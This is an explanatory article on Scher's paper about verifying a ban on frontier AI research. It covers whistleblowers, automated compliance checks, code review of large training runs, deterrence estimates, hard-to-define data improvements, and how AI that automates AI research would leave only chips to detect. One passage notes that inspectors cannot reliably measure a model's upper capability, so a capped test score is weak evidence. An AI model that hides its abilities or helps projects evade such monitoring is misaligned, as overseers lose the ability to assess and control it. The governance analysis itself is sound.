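Scher thinks whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work would be the best ways to find secret projects. For declared organizations, the paper favors automated checks, which could report a violation without showing human inspectors a company's secrets. A secret team could develop a new technique on eight chips but might want a big cluster to train a powerful model with it, and inspectors would be monitoring nearly all big clusters. If they reviewed the code of every large declared run, they could spot an unpublished method. Code review would not stop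 a government with a large hidden cluster of its own.

Research becomes easier to detect as it gets closer to a frontier model. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a team trying to advance capabilities eventually has to test its ideas at scale. There are also fairly few people to watch. Scher estimates that tens of thousands could make a relevant contribution, and a government that recruited the best of them into a secret program might struggle to explain their absence.

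A ban would discourage many researchers even if inspectors caught few of them, because most people and companies obey laws that carry serious penalties, and investors would stop paying for the work. Scher informally guesses that effort on frontier AI research would fall to between 1% and 10% of its previous level. If progress slowed tenfold, the year and a half in the worked example would become about 15 years. Progress would probably fall by less than effort, since the remaining researchers would concentrate on the most promising ideas. Still, no plausible improvement in satellites would add as much time as even a threefold slowdown.

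Governments would first have to agree on what to ban, a question that Scher leaves aside. The same technique often makes a model cheaper to train and to run, and governments that let people keep using existing models would presumably want them to run cheaply. Better data would be even harder to control. Patel and Han's experiment suggests that it contributed about three times as much as better model methods, at least at small scale, and Scher expects that inspectors would struggle to detect or even define improvements in data. Limits on algorithms alone could therefore leave much of the progress untouched. Scher also acknowledges the risk that close monitoring of researchers' work would help governments suppress legitimate science or spy on their critics.

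How long large-scale training stays visible depends most on whether AI systems learn to do AI research themselves. A secret project now needs scarce experts as well as chips, and those experts could reveal it. Scher notes that once AI can replace them, only the chips are necessary, and a government could run as many copies of its AI researchers as its hardware allowed. Scher would therefore try to prevent anyone from training such systems, for instance by limiting code to 5% of the training data and capping scores on tests of AI research skill. But inspectors cannot yet reliably determine the upper limit of a model's abilities, so a score below the cap would be weak evidence that the model lacks the skill.

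Such a rule would also have to be in place before the models are trained. *The Closing Window* points out that the parameters of the leading downloadable models take up about a terabyte, and that ordinary training leaves copies on many different machines. A developer could delete a dangerous model and have no way to prove it. Once such a model existed, visible training sites would help inspectors much less, because they would have to find every small cluster that could run a copy.
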